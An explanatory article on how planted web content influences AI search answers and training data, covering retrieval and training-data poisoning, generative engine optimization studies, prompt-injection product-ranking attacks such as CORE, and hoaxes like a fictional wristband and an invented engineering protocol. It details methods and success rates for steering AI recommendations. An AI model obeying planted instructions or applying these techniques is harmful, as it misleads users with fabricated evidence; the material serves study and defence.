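# Manipulating the web that AI systems read and learn from

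## How web text reaches an AI model

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take in text from the web in two ways. Developers train the underlying model on a very large copy of the web before releasing it. When somebody asks a question, the system can also search the web and write its answer from the pages it finds, usually with links to them. Products that do this are called AI search. Anyone who can publish a page can try to influence either step, and marketers, propagandists, fraudsters and protesters now do. A planted document is a page, post or comment that someone publishes so that an AI system will read it.

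On the retrieval route, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, without changing the model. Researchers call an attack on this step retrieval poisoning. On the training route, the text alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and an attack on this route is called training-data poisoning. Press coverage often confuses the two. In the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) report *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology asks readers to distinguish them. Lian says most of what people call brainwashing an AI is closer to putting doctored files in the reference material it consults.

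To illustrate both routes, suppose Halvern, a small fictional maker of dehumidifiers, publishes an article on the quietest machines for a bedroom. The article puts Halvern's own product first and cites an independent noise test that never took place.

### The article in a search

First, a program called a crawler, which follows links and copies pages, has to fetch the article and add it to an index, the stored collection that a search runs over. OpenAI has separate crawlers for search and for training, and site owners can use a file called robots.txt to allow one but not the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

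If a user then asks ChatGPT which dehumidifier is quiet enough to sleep next to, the system will probably not search for those exact words. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search switched on, and recorded its searches over thirteen runs. The model split each question into about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of the queries.

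The search pulls candidate pages from the index and ranks them. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a quick keyword match narrows the field, and software then compares the query with each remaining page by meaning. The software turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. An article that answers the user's question in the user's own terms has a fair chance at this stage, though Chen and Koudas found that text match explained little of ChatGPT's ranking. The rest depended on signals they could not observe.

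Models cite few of the pages they retrieve. The model in their study consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list and under 4% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth, and all the pages it cited came from its own search results. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT website, using the data it streams to the browser. It found about 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 citations per answer with GPT-5.5 Instant, using a broader definition of citation that includes supporting pages the user may not see. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting, ran about twelve queries and collected more than seventy candidates but cited only about eight.

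The model then writes its answer. If Halvern's article is among the retrieved pages, its imaginary noise test appears in the same plain text as real ones. The order of the sources affects how often some models cite them. When Chen and Koudas presented the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers if it came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

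The last step attaches citations, which are weaker evidence than they look. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a link can be present without supporting the sentence it is attached to. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named it either in 46% of cases. They attribute this to the model's memory, but some of these mentions could equally come from pages that the model read and did not cite. In that case, Halvern's article could influence an answer without being cited.

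### The article in a training corpus

Commercial developers publish little about their training data. Anthropic describes its training data for Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix that includes public web text, and mentions deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models, so readers can follow a web page through the process described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

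Their starting point, like that of many other developers, was Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that gives away an archive of web pages dating back to 2008. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) announced 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, including 0.7 billion addresses the crawler had never visited before. That is still a small sample of the web, and Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive holds the entire web. The crawler may therefore miss Halvern's article. If it does not, the article becomes available to many developers at once. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* cites a Mozilla audit in which 64% of language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl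 data in some form.

A curation pipeline turns the archive's crawled pages into a training corpus for the model. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents captured up to the end of 2024. Text extraction stripped out the page code. Filters then removed blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removed exact copies, near copies and long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion. If Halvern had pasted its article onto forty websites, deduplication would have removed most of those copies.

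Two small classifiers sorted the remainder into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 grades of quality. The team drew more heavily on the better grades and allowed the best pages to repeat up to seven times. The final training mix included text from 3.15 billion web documents, about a third of those left after deduplication.

None of these steps would reveal that the noise test was made up. The quality classifier learned from examples of good writing, largely chat exchanges and answers to questions, and a fluent article can resemble those whether or not it is true. *FLUX* (2026) describes most Common Crawl pipelines as similar in their core design, with general rules aimed at low-information text. One exception, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), used a filter model that scores each page for factual accuracy, among other qualities. But such a filter relies mainly on its own training, which is unlikely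 to have covered the noise level of a Halvern dehumidifier.

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model's weights are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in the corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. In a corpus that large, one article only very slightly strengthens the model's association between Halvern's name and quiet machines. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. They select or generate most of this material specifically for post-training, but the model still starts this phase with whatever associations it learned from the web.

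### Speed, reach, visibility and removal

Retrieval is the faster route, since an article can appear in answers once a search crawler has indexed it. An article can reach a model through training only when the next model is trained. Olmo 3, released near the end of 2025, used web text that stopped in December 2024. The gap varies. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 at January 2026, while a summary by Anthropic (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists web crawling up to July 2026. For anything after the cutoff, a model depends on what is in its input. The software developer Simon Willison quotes standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic supplies news about export controls that the model could not have learned in training.

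Web archives keep old text even after it is deleted from the live web. The corpus in *CuraWeb* (2026) draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a model trained on it today can still learn from a page that its owner deleted in 2015.

A retrieved page affects an answer only when the search returns it, and the search can return different pages for the same question. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant the same questions twenty times each, 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run. A learned association, by contrast, is present wherever the model is used, including in conversations without search and in products that other companies build on the model.

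When a model retrieves a page, its answer often includes a link that a suspicious reader can open. But if the model came to associate Halvern with quietness during training, it normally cannot identify the article responsible.

The routes differ most in how easily content can be removed. The operator of an AI search product can block a page as soon as someone identifies it. Site owners can also withdraw their own pages, and OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to register a change in robots.txt. Blocking a page ends its influence on new searches, though the same claim may still appear on other sites. Deleting a source does not change a model already trained on it. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model may keep producing personal information after the person concerned has taken it off the web. Researchers are working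 on ways to edit individual facts out of the weights without damaging the model's other abilities. Without such a method, the developer may have to retrain the model.

The routes influence each other. Chen and Koudas found that GPT-5.4 nano wrote a brand into its searches 67% of the time when it already associated the brand with the question, against 11% otherwise. What a model learned in training therefore affects which pages it retrieves. In the other direction, Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which AI-written text goes onto the web, later models retrieve it or train on it, and claims from a single source appear to come from many independent ones.

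### False evidence, instructions and altered weights

Halvern's article works as false evidence. The model treats it as information, as it is meant to do with a web page, but the information is wrong. This works best in a data void, a question with so little reliable text that whoever publishes first supplies the answer. Chen and Koudas measured something close to this when they repeated their study on little-known vendors of business software. If a cited third-party page named one of these vendors, the odds that ChatGPT's answer also named it were about 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were about 4 times higher. These are associations, not experimental results, but they fit the obvious explanation that a model with no knowledge of its own relies on whatever page it finds.

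A planted text can also give an instruction. Halvern could add a passage addressed to the AI system, telling it to favour Halvern's product. Prompt injection is text in a document or link that the model treats as an instruction rather than as information. It is possible because the user's request and the retrieved page reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and outside adversaries among the people who can embed such instructions in web pages. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". A filter that looks for injected commands would not catch the false noise test, which contains no commands.

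Other planted texts take effect by changing the model's weights. The model may simply learn a favourable association with a name, or it may learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

### From search rankings to a single answer

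People wrote for machine readers long before chatbots. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of making a page rank higher in a conventional search engine through its wording, its links and the signals of quality that the engine measures. Much SEO is harmless, and some improves the page. A cruder approach is the content farm, a site or network that publishes large volumes of cheaply produced text for machines to find. The equivalent of SEO for AI search is generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI search cites it or repeats its claims.

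Even when a content farm reached the top of a search results page, readers saw its name beside nine others and could compare them. Users told the Beijing Youth Daily that they used to open several links and judge for themselves, but now receive a single conclusion in a confident tone. Wen and colleagues add that search engines label sponsored results, whereas promotion inside a retrieved page passes into the answer unlabeled. The model now compares the sources, and the user sees only a few of the pages it consulted.

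AI search can't simply rely on older search engines' rankings to filter out bad pages. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. ChatGPT may therefore find a bad page that Google has pushed down its rankings.

The most common visible motive is sales, which ranges from ordinary marketing to deceit. Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) advises businesses that a presence in AI training data now matters as much as search rankings once did. In one deceptive case, Chinese AI platforms recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. Other motives are political, as with the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, or fraudulent, as when a criminal wants a chatbot to give out a false telephone number for a bank. Authors acting in protest may want nothing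 from the reader, only to keep AI systems away from a site or to make its text useless to them.

Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl for prompt injections on public websites. According to SecurityWeek, they found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimization and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks.

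## Generative engine optimization: writing pages for AI answers

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*, a paper written on behalf of website owners. Conventional search engines send visitors to a site, but AI answers often remove the reason to visit, and site owners could not see how a chatbot chose its sources. The researchers wanted to know which changes to a page would give it more space in the answer.

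Their test set, GEO-bench, has 10,000 questions. Many are real queries to Bing and Google, and others come from Oxford essay papers, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and GPT-4. Each question comes with the text of Google's top five results. The experiments used 1,000 of the questions. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an answer with citations from the five pages. The researchers then picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it, and had GPT-3.5 answer again.

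The paper compared nine ways of rewriting a page. Four added material: quotations, references to sources, statistics, or more of the query's keywords, which is an old SEO trick. The other five changed the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words.

### A measure of visibility

In a list of links, a page's visibility is its rank. A written answer has no such list, so Aggarwal and colleagues counted the words in the sentences that cite a source and gave more weight to sentences near the top:

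$$\mathrm{Imp}(c,r)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|\,e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s\in S_r}|s|}$$

Here $c$ is the source and $r$ is the answer. $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite the source, $S_r$ is the set of all sentences in the answer, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence and $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is its place in the answer. If a sentence cites several sources, they share its words equally. A last step rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 across all the sources in an answer.

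Suppose a chatbot answers a question about quiet dehumidifiers in four sentences, using the article by Halvern, the fictional manufacturer, and a review in a fictional magazine. Here $|S|$ is the number of sentences, and positions start at 1.

| Sentence | Words | Cites | Weight | Halvern | Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Halvern | 0.779 | 23.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | Magazine | 0.607 | 0 | 12.1 |
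| 3 | 20 | Magazine | 0.472 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 10 | Both | 0.368 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 80 | | | 25.2 | 23.4 |

Dividing by 80 words gives 0.315 for Halvern and 0.293 for the magazine, or 0.52 and 0.48 when rescaled to sum to 1. The magazine has more words, 45 to 35, but Halvern scores higher because it has the opening sentence. The score doesn't depend on what the sentences say, so Halvern would do just as well if the opening sentence warned readers against its product.

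An unchanged page scored 19.3 out of 100 for visibility, close to the 20 it would get if five sources had equal shares. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, improving fluency to 24.7 and adding references to 24.6. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7. The paper's claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40% is based on the quotation result. In a test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, a gain of about 20%.

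### Do the gains hold up?

A critical survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the best result on one metric in one set-up. The survey also gives a "low" rating to the claim that honest GEO durably makes pages easier to find across several engines.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, ran a broader test and found almost no effect. They used more than 1,900 queries about shop products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates, and measured how early the answer cited a page. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, none did. On general web questions, adding statistics to a page made GPT-4o mini cite it about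 half a place later on average.

The order of the pages in the model's input affected citations far more than rewriting did. For shop products, the best rewriting method was to put a summary for the model at the top of the page, which moved the page up 0.36 places in the order of citations. Putting the unchanged page first in the input moved it up 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier paper's to the metric the earlier paper used, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. That is a fair point about plain word counts, but they also say that the earlier paper's position-adjusted scores generally fall, and its results show those scores rising for eight of the nine methods. The two papers also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

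Both experiments gave the model a fixed set of pages, so neither could test whether a rewrite helps a page get found. Chen and Koudas studied how pages get found. Besides replaying their 651 questions about home internet, they asked three engines the same questions every day for 90 days in the summer of 2026 and collected 396,188 citations.

The engines cited sources very differently. ChatGPT's model cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to the internet providers' own websites. Gemini's cited 10.1 pages per answer, with 83% of citations going to third-party sites and 13% to Reddit alone. Perplexity's cited nothing in 96% of its answers. A seller could therefore reasonably pursue ChatGPT citations by improving its own website, while Gemini citations depend more on what other people write. However, Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' APIs,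 and the consumer apps may cite differently.

They also checked the page features that GEO advisers most often recommend. The table shows how many more citations pages with each feature received, first compared with pages across all websites and then only with pages on the same website.

| Feature | Across websites | Within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer (FAQ) block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
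| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data (machine-readable labels) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the figures in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The features are more common on websites that engines cite often for other reasons. FAQ blocks, for example, appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. An adviser who compares popular sites with obscure ones will therefore find that FAQ blocks appear to increase citations. The same pattern appeared in a second set of questions, about little-known business software.

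Within a website, pages that closely matched users' questions were cited more often. A title match one standard deviation closer was associated with 14.1% more citations, and a closer paragraph match with 15.5% more. Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while how often and how high a page appeared in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. These are associations, since nobody changed the pages to test the effect. They suggest that sellers should focus first on getting their pages retrieved, and that there is better evidence for answering questions in users' own terms than for adding boxes and labels.

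### Attacks on product rankings

Text written to directly influence which product a model chooses has produced much larger effects. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, published 50 web pages, some containing prompt injections, for invented cameras, books and news outlets. They asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. They mainly measured the recommendation rate, the share of answers in which the engine recommended a given product.

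Bing recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of answers when they competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Adding injections raised the rate to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. Another experiment placed an injection on a separate page to promote one invented news site and suppress its rivals. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successes the answer never mentioned the page containing the injection.

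The researchers' pages ranked too low to turn up in the engines' normal searches, so the researchers had to tell the engines to search that website. The rates therefore measure what systems from early 2024 did after retrieving a page. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building further protections.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, avoided explicit commands. Their method, CORE, adds text to a product listing, observes where the model ranks the product, and revises the text until the product rises. The most effective additions read like a shopper's reasoning or a customer review. The success measure is the promotion success rate, the share of $N$ trials in which the product's rank $r_i$ is $k$ or better:

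$$\mathrm{PSR@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i\le k]$$

The test used Amazon listings from 15 categories, with ten products per query, and the researchers always promoted the product at the bottom of the list. Without CORE the success rate was 0%, because the models largely kept the order they received. With CORE's best version, the product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%, on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The conditions were favourable, since the model that judged the review-style text had usually also helped to tune it. The review-style text is still a problem for filters, because a standard check for unnatural wording scored it close to ordinary listings, though the same check easily caught another variant of CORE that adds nonsense strings.

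Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested CORE and four other methods on live pages with current models. Three of the researchers had also worked on CORE. The team invented 80 brands and gave each six product pages with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One page had plain template text, and each of the other five used a different rewriting method. ChatGPT with GPT-6 put CORE's page first for 76.3% of the brands, Grok for 67.5% and Gemini 3.6 for 66.3%, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The team gave the engines the page addresses directly, so this experiment did not test search either.

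Given the same text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead ranked CORE's page near the bottom, at 5.56 out of 6 on average, and most often preferred the plain original. In the earlier study by Jin and colleagues, Claude 4 had been the most responsive of the four models. The newer Claude may have learned to mark down this kind of writing. Or the text may have suited other models better, because the researchers tuned it on rankings from GPT-4o and ChatGPT. The order of the pages also affected the rankings. At equal prices, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5% of brands when the researchers shuffled the pages, but for under 30% in each of two fixed orders.

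### When every seller manipulates

Nestaas and colleagues argue that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by using manipulation whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had used it.

In a made-up example, the chatbot recommends Halvern and a rival in 60% of its answers each if both write honest pages. If only Halvern manipulates, it gets 80% and the rival 20%. If both do, the chatbot discounts their pages or gives muddled answers, and each gets 35%. Halvern therefore does better by manipulating, whether the rival is honest (80% instead of 60%) or not (35% instead of 20%). The rival has the same incentive, so both manipulate and end up at 35%, although each would have got 60% if both had been honest.

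The experiment followed this pattern with four competing products. An honest seller could raise its recommendation rate by using injections, no matter how many of the others already did. But when all four used them, every product did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after encountering several injections, which also left users without an answer.

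Ordinary GEO leads to a milder outcome. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain from a rewriting method shrank towards zero as more sellers adopted it, leaving sellers on average roughly where they had started, minus the cost of the rewriting. Individual sites could still gain or lose visibility. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five sources at once, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%.

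*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models sellers' dilemma over whether to attack as an indefinitely repeated game, and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The paper suggests making manipulation more expensive and using reputation systems to reward long-term good behaviour. Reputation systems would be less effective against sellers who can abandon one website and open another.

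### Where clarity ends and manipulation begins

The marketers' case is strongest for small firms. Conventional search ranks sites higher when many others link to them, and few sites link to a new business. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that AI search, which reads the text itself, gives these firms a chance to compete by writing better pages. A page that states its facts clearly and gives its sources also helps human readers.

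Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*. They consider GEO benign as long as the content stays truthful and verifiable, and malicious when sellers use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or prompt injection. Both kinds of seller want more exposure but accept different limits on how they get it.

By that standard, one of the original GEO methods, adding statistics, is questionable. Aggarwal and colleagues presented it as non-adversarial, but Kong and colleagues point out that its prompt asks for compelling statistics and allows hypothetical ones. Their automated checker compared the rewritten descriptions with the product specifications and flagged all 80 that used this method, for claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A seller with real test results could add statistics honestly.

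The checker flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but it did not examine the customer reviews, which the researchers had rewritten with every method. A real seller who rewrote customer reviews would be deceiving readers even if every number were correct.

Nestaas and colleagues describe a case that is harder to police. Language models favour text that echoes the user's question, and traditional SEO guidance treats such matching as good practice. If people ask for the best and cheapest smartphone, a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones is likely to do well, even if the claim is false. Google's spam policies ban older tricks such as keyword stuffing, but a platform can't catch this one without judging whether the claim is true.

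Wen and colleagues argue that readers need to know who is behind a text as well as whether it is accurate. GEO companies produce many posts for a client and distribute them to sites that AI engines often cite, such as Reddit. Even if every statement in a post is true, readers would give it less weight if they knew the manufacturer had paid for it. US consumer protection rules require labels on advertisements, but these posts reach AI answers unlabeled, which gives companies that hide their interest an advantage over those that advertise openly.

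Wen and colleagues want AI answers to carry a label when a cited source shows clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags. They limit the label to clear signals because they accept that broader labelling would wrongly cast doubt on honest pages. But sellers add many of these signals themselves, so the label will mostly mark sellers who already disclose their interest and miss the rest.

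Wen and colleagues also worry about concentration. A model reads only a limited number of top-ranked pages, so a small edit can move a page above the cutoff and, in a widely used system, change what very many people are told. Citations let users check the pages that made the cutoff but not those that narrowly missed it. The researchers therefore propose that engines offer users an alternative set of evidence.

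To test this sensitivity, they reworded 30 questions and compared the websites that seven OpenAI and Gemini models cited. With the Gemini models, the cited websites changed for every question. This makes it harder for any single page to dominate, since a page cited for one wording may not be cited for another. Chen and Koudas likewise found that the pages ChatGPT cited for the same question overlapped by only 15% between two runs on the same day. A seller who wants to appear consistently probably needs many pages on many sites, which would favour companies with large marketing budgets over the small businesses that GEO was supposed to help.

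## Fictional products and people in AI answers

Most GEO experiments skip the search step, but researchers can include it by inventing a product or person. If no web page mentions a product, and chatbots begin to describe it after someone publishes an article about it, the article is almost certainly the reason. Two hoaxes by journalists in early 2026 used this method, and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai then used it with controls.

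### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every 15 March, China's state broadcaster CCTV airs a programme that exposes bad business practices. In 2026 one segment covered companies that sell GEO. A manager at one of them told reporters it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any AI platform. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries CCTV's text of the segment, including a demonstration by an industry insider.

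The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and gave it details of the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It posted two of them to accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model repeated the invented "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", described the wristband as suitable for older users, and cited an article posted that morning.

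Over three days the program published eleven more articles: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and a user review. The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming one. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that two models recommended it within hours, but in CCTV's text only the answer to the direct question about the Apollo-9 came that fast.

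Asking for a good wristband was a harder test than asking about the Apollo-9 by name. Practically everything online about the Apollo-9 came from the insider, so a model asked about it by name had few other sources, while a general request also brings up real wristbands. CCTV does not say how many models the insider asked, or how many times, so nobody can work out a success rate. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, calls the demonstration "staged" for CCTV and sees it as part of a wider state campaign about "AI poisoning".

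CCTV did not name the models either. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said its Qwen model's core reasoning capability was unaffected. Alibaba's reply doesn't rule out retrieval poisoning, which can change a model's answers without affecting its reasoning. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, some chatbots still recommended the wristband to users a day after the broadcast, although most had begun to say that it was not real.

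### The hot-dog championship

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, heard from a search expert that a single blog post could change what chatbots told people. He tested this by publishing an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and also listed invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that his site gets little traffic, but that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the article's claims within 24 hours.

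Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, repeated the text nearly word for word. ChatGPT repeated the claim too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the fabricated article. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, names the same three products as repeating the claim.

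Germain also wrote an article about made-up traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's podcast searched for them during the interview, AI Overviews described two of the officers.

Publicity changed some of the answers. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT offered a list of hypothetical champions, and when asked for real information, it attributed Germain's title to a misleading or humorous source. But The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item of 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both reports may be accurate, since results vary between runs.

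Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain attributes this to the several pages that by then supported the original claim, including a BBC article that repeated it to debunk it.

### Which sites AI search cites, and who can post on them

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI search platforms. ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity mainly serve the English-language web, while DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao are Chinese.

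In March 2026 the researchers asked each platform 120 questions, once each, about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. They collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. On DeepSeek, the 20 most-cited domains received 20.5% of the citations. On Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, the top 20 received 70.8%, and a fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT's most-cited source was Wikipedia, with only 3.2% of its citations. Sites connected with ByteDance, which owns Doubao, received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, about 13 times their share on the other platforms.

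The platforms also draw on different parts of the web. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists shared about six or seven domains, and an English-language platform and a Chinese one usually shared fewer. An article that reaches one chatbot's users may therefore never reach another's.

Ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of each platform's top 20 favoured domains. To test how easy this was, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and post harmless test articles. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. On eighteen, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Others were much stricter. Reddit, for instance, required new accounts to earn karma, a score based on other users' votes, and its communities often deleted posts.

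A publishing platform checks whether a post breaks its rules, and another company's search system later presents that post as evidence. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a citation–governance gap.

### Tracing an answer to a planted post

Citations are weak evidence of what shaped an answer, so Liu and colleagues put markers in their articles: invented names, report numbers or precise figures that appeared nowhere else. Their main invented concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an engineering method that supposedly cut a fault in fuel tanks by 94.7%. If a chatbot explains the protocol and gives that figure, it must have drawn on the planted text.

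The inference depends on the subject being new. Before publishing, the researchers asked every platform about it and calculated what they call prior knowledge density:

$$\mathrm{PKD}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(t)$$

Here $t$ is the topic and $N$ is the number of platforms, in this case ten. $S_i(t)$ is 1 if platform $i$ makes at least one specific factual claim about the topic, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers accepted a topic only if the result was below 0.05. A claim from a single platform would have produced 0.1, so a topic passed only if none of the ten made one. For subjects that people already discuss, the team applied the same test to the markers instead, and also checked that ordinary web searches did not find the markers.

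After publication, the researchers measured the share of answers that linked to a planted article (the cite rate) and the share that contained a marker, with or without a link (the marker rate). On Doubao, for example, 30 of 35 answers about the protocol linked to an article (86%) and 23 contained a marker (66%). Two researchers checked possible paraphrases by hand and left out any they could not agree on.

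### What the platforms repeated

In April 2026 the team published 27 articles on three topics across nine publishing platforms, which it chose from those that AI search already cited often. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI platforms had cited an article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

| Platform | Answers counted | Cite rate | Marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English-language web** | | | |
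| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| **Chinese web** | | | |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Qwen | – | never cited | – |
| DeepSeek | – | never cited | – |

These rates exclude the days before each platform first cited a planted article. Yuanbao's perfect score is based on only five answers. Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

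Perplexity linked to the articles in more than a third of its answers without repeating any of their distinctive claims, so counting citations alone would have overstated the articles' influence. Doubao had the highest marker rate, although ByteDance had said a month earlier that it was unaffected. The result shows that Doubao was vulnerable to the same kind of planting, but not that ByteDance's statement was false, because the company was responding to the CCTV investigation.

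The other two topics did worse. One was an invented ergonomic keyboard. Three platforms, all Chinese, cited the articles about it. Once a platform had found these articles, 36% of its answers cited one, but under 5% contained a marker. Qwen, which ignored the protocol, cited them most often. The other topic was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Qwen, Wenxin and Perplexity cited the articles on this debate, and only 3 of 85 answers contained a marker.

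Southern (2026) told marketers in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that topics other than the protocol mostly "didn't land". That summary is fair for the English-language platforms in this test, since none cited the keyboard and only Perplexity cited the opinion articles.

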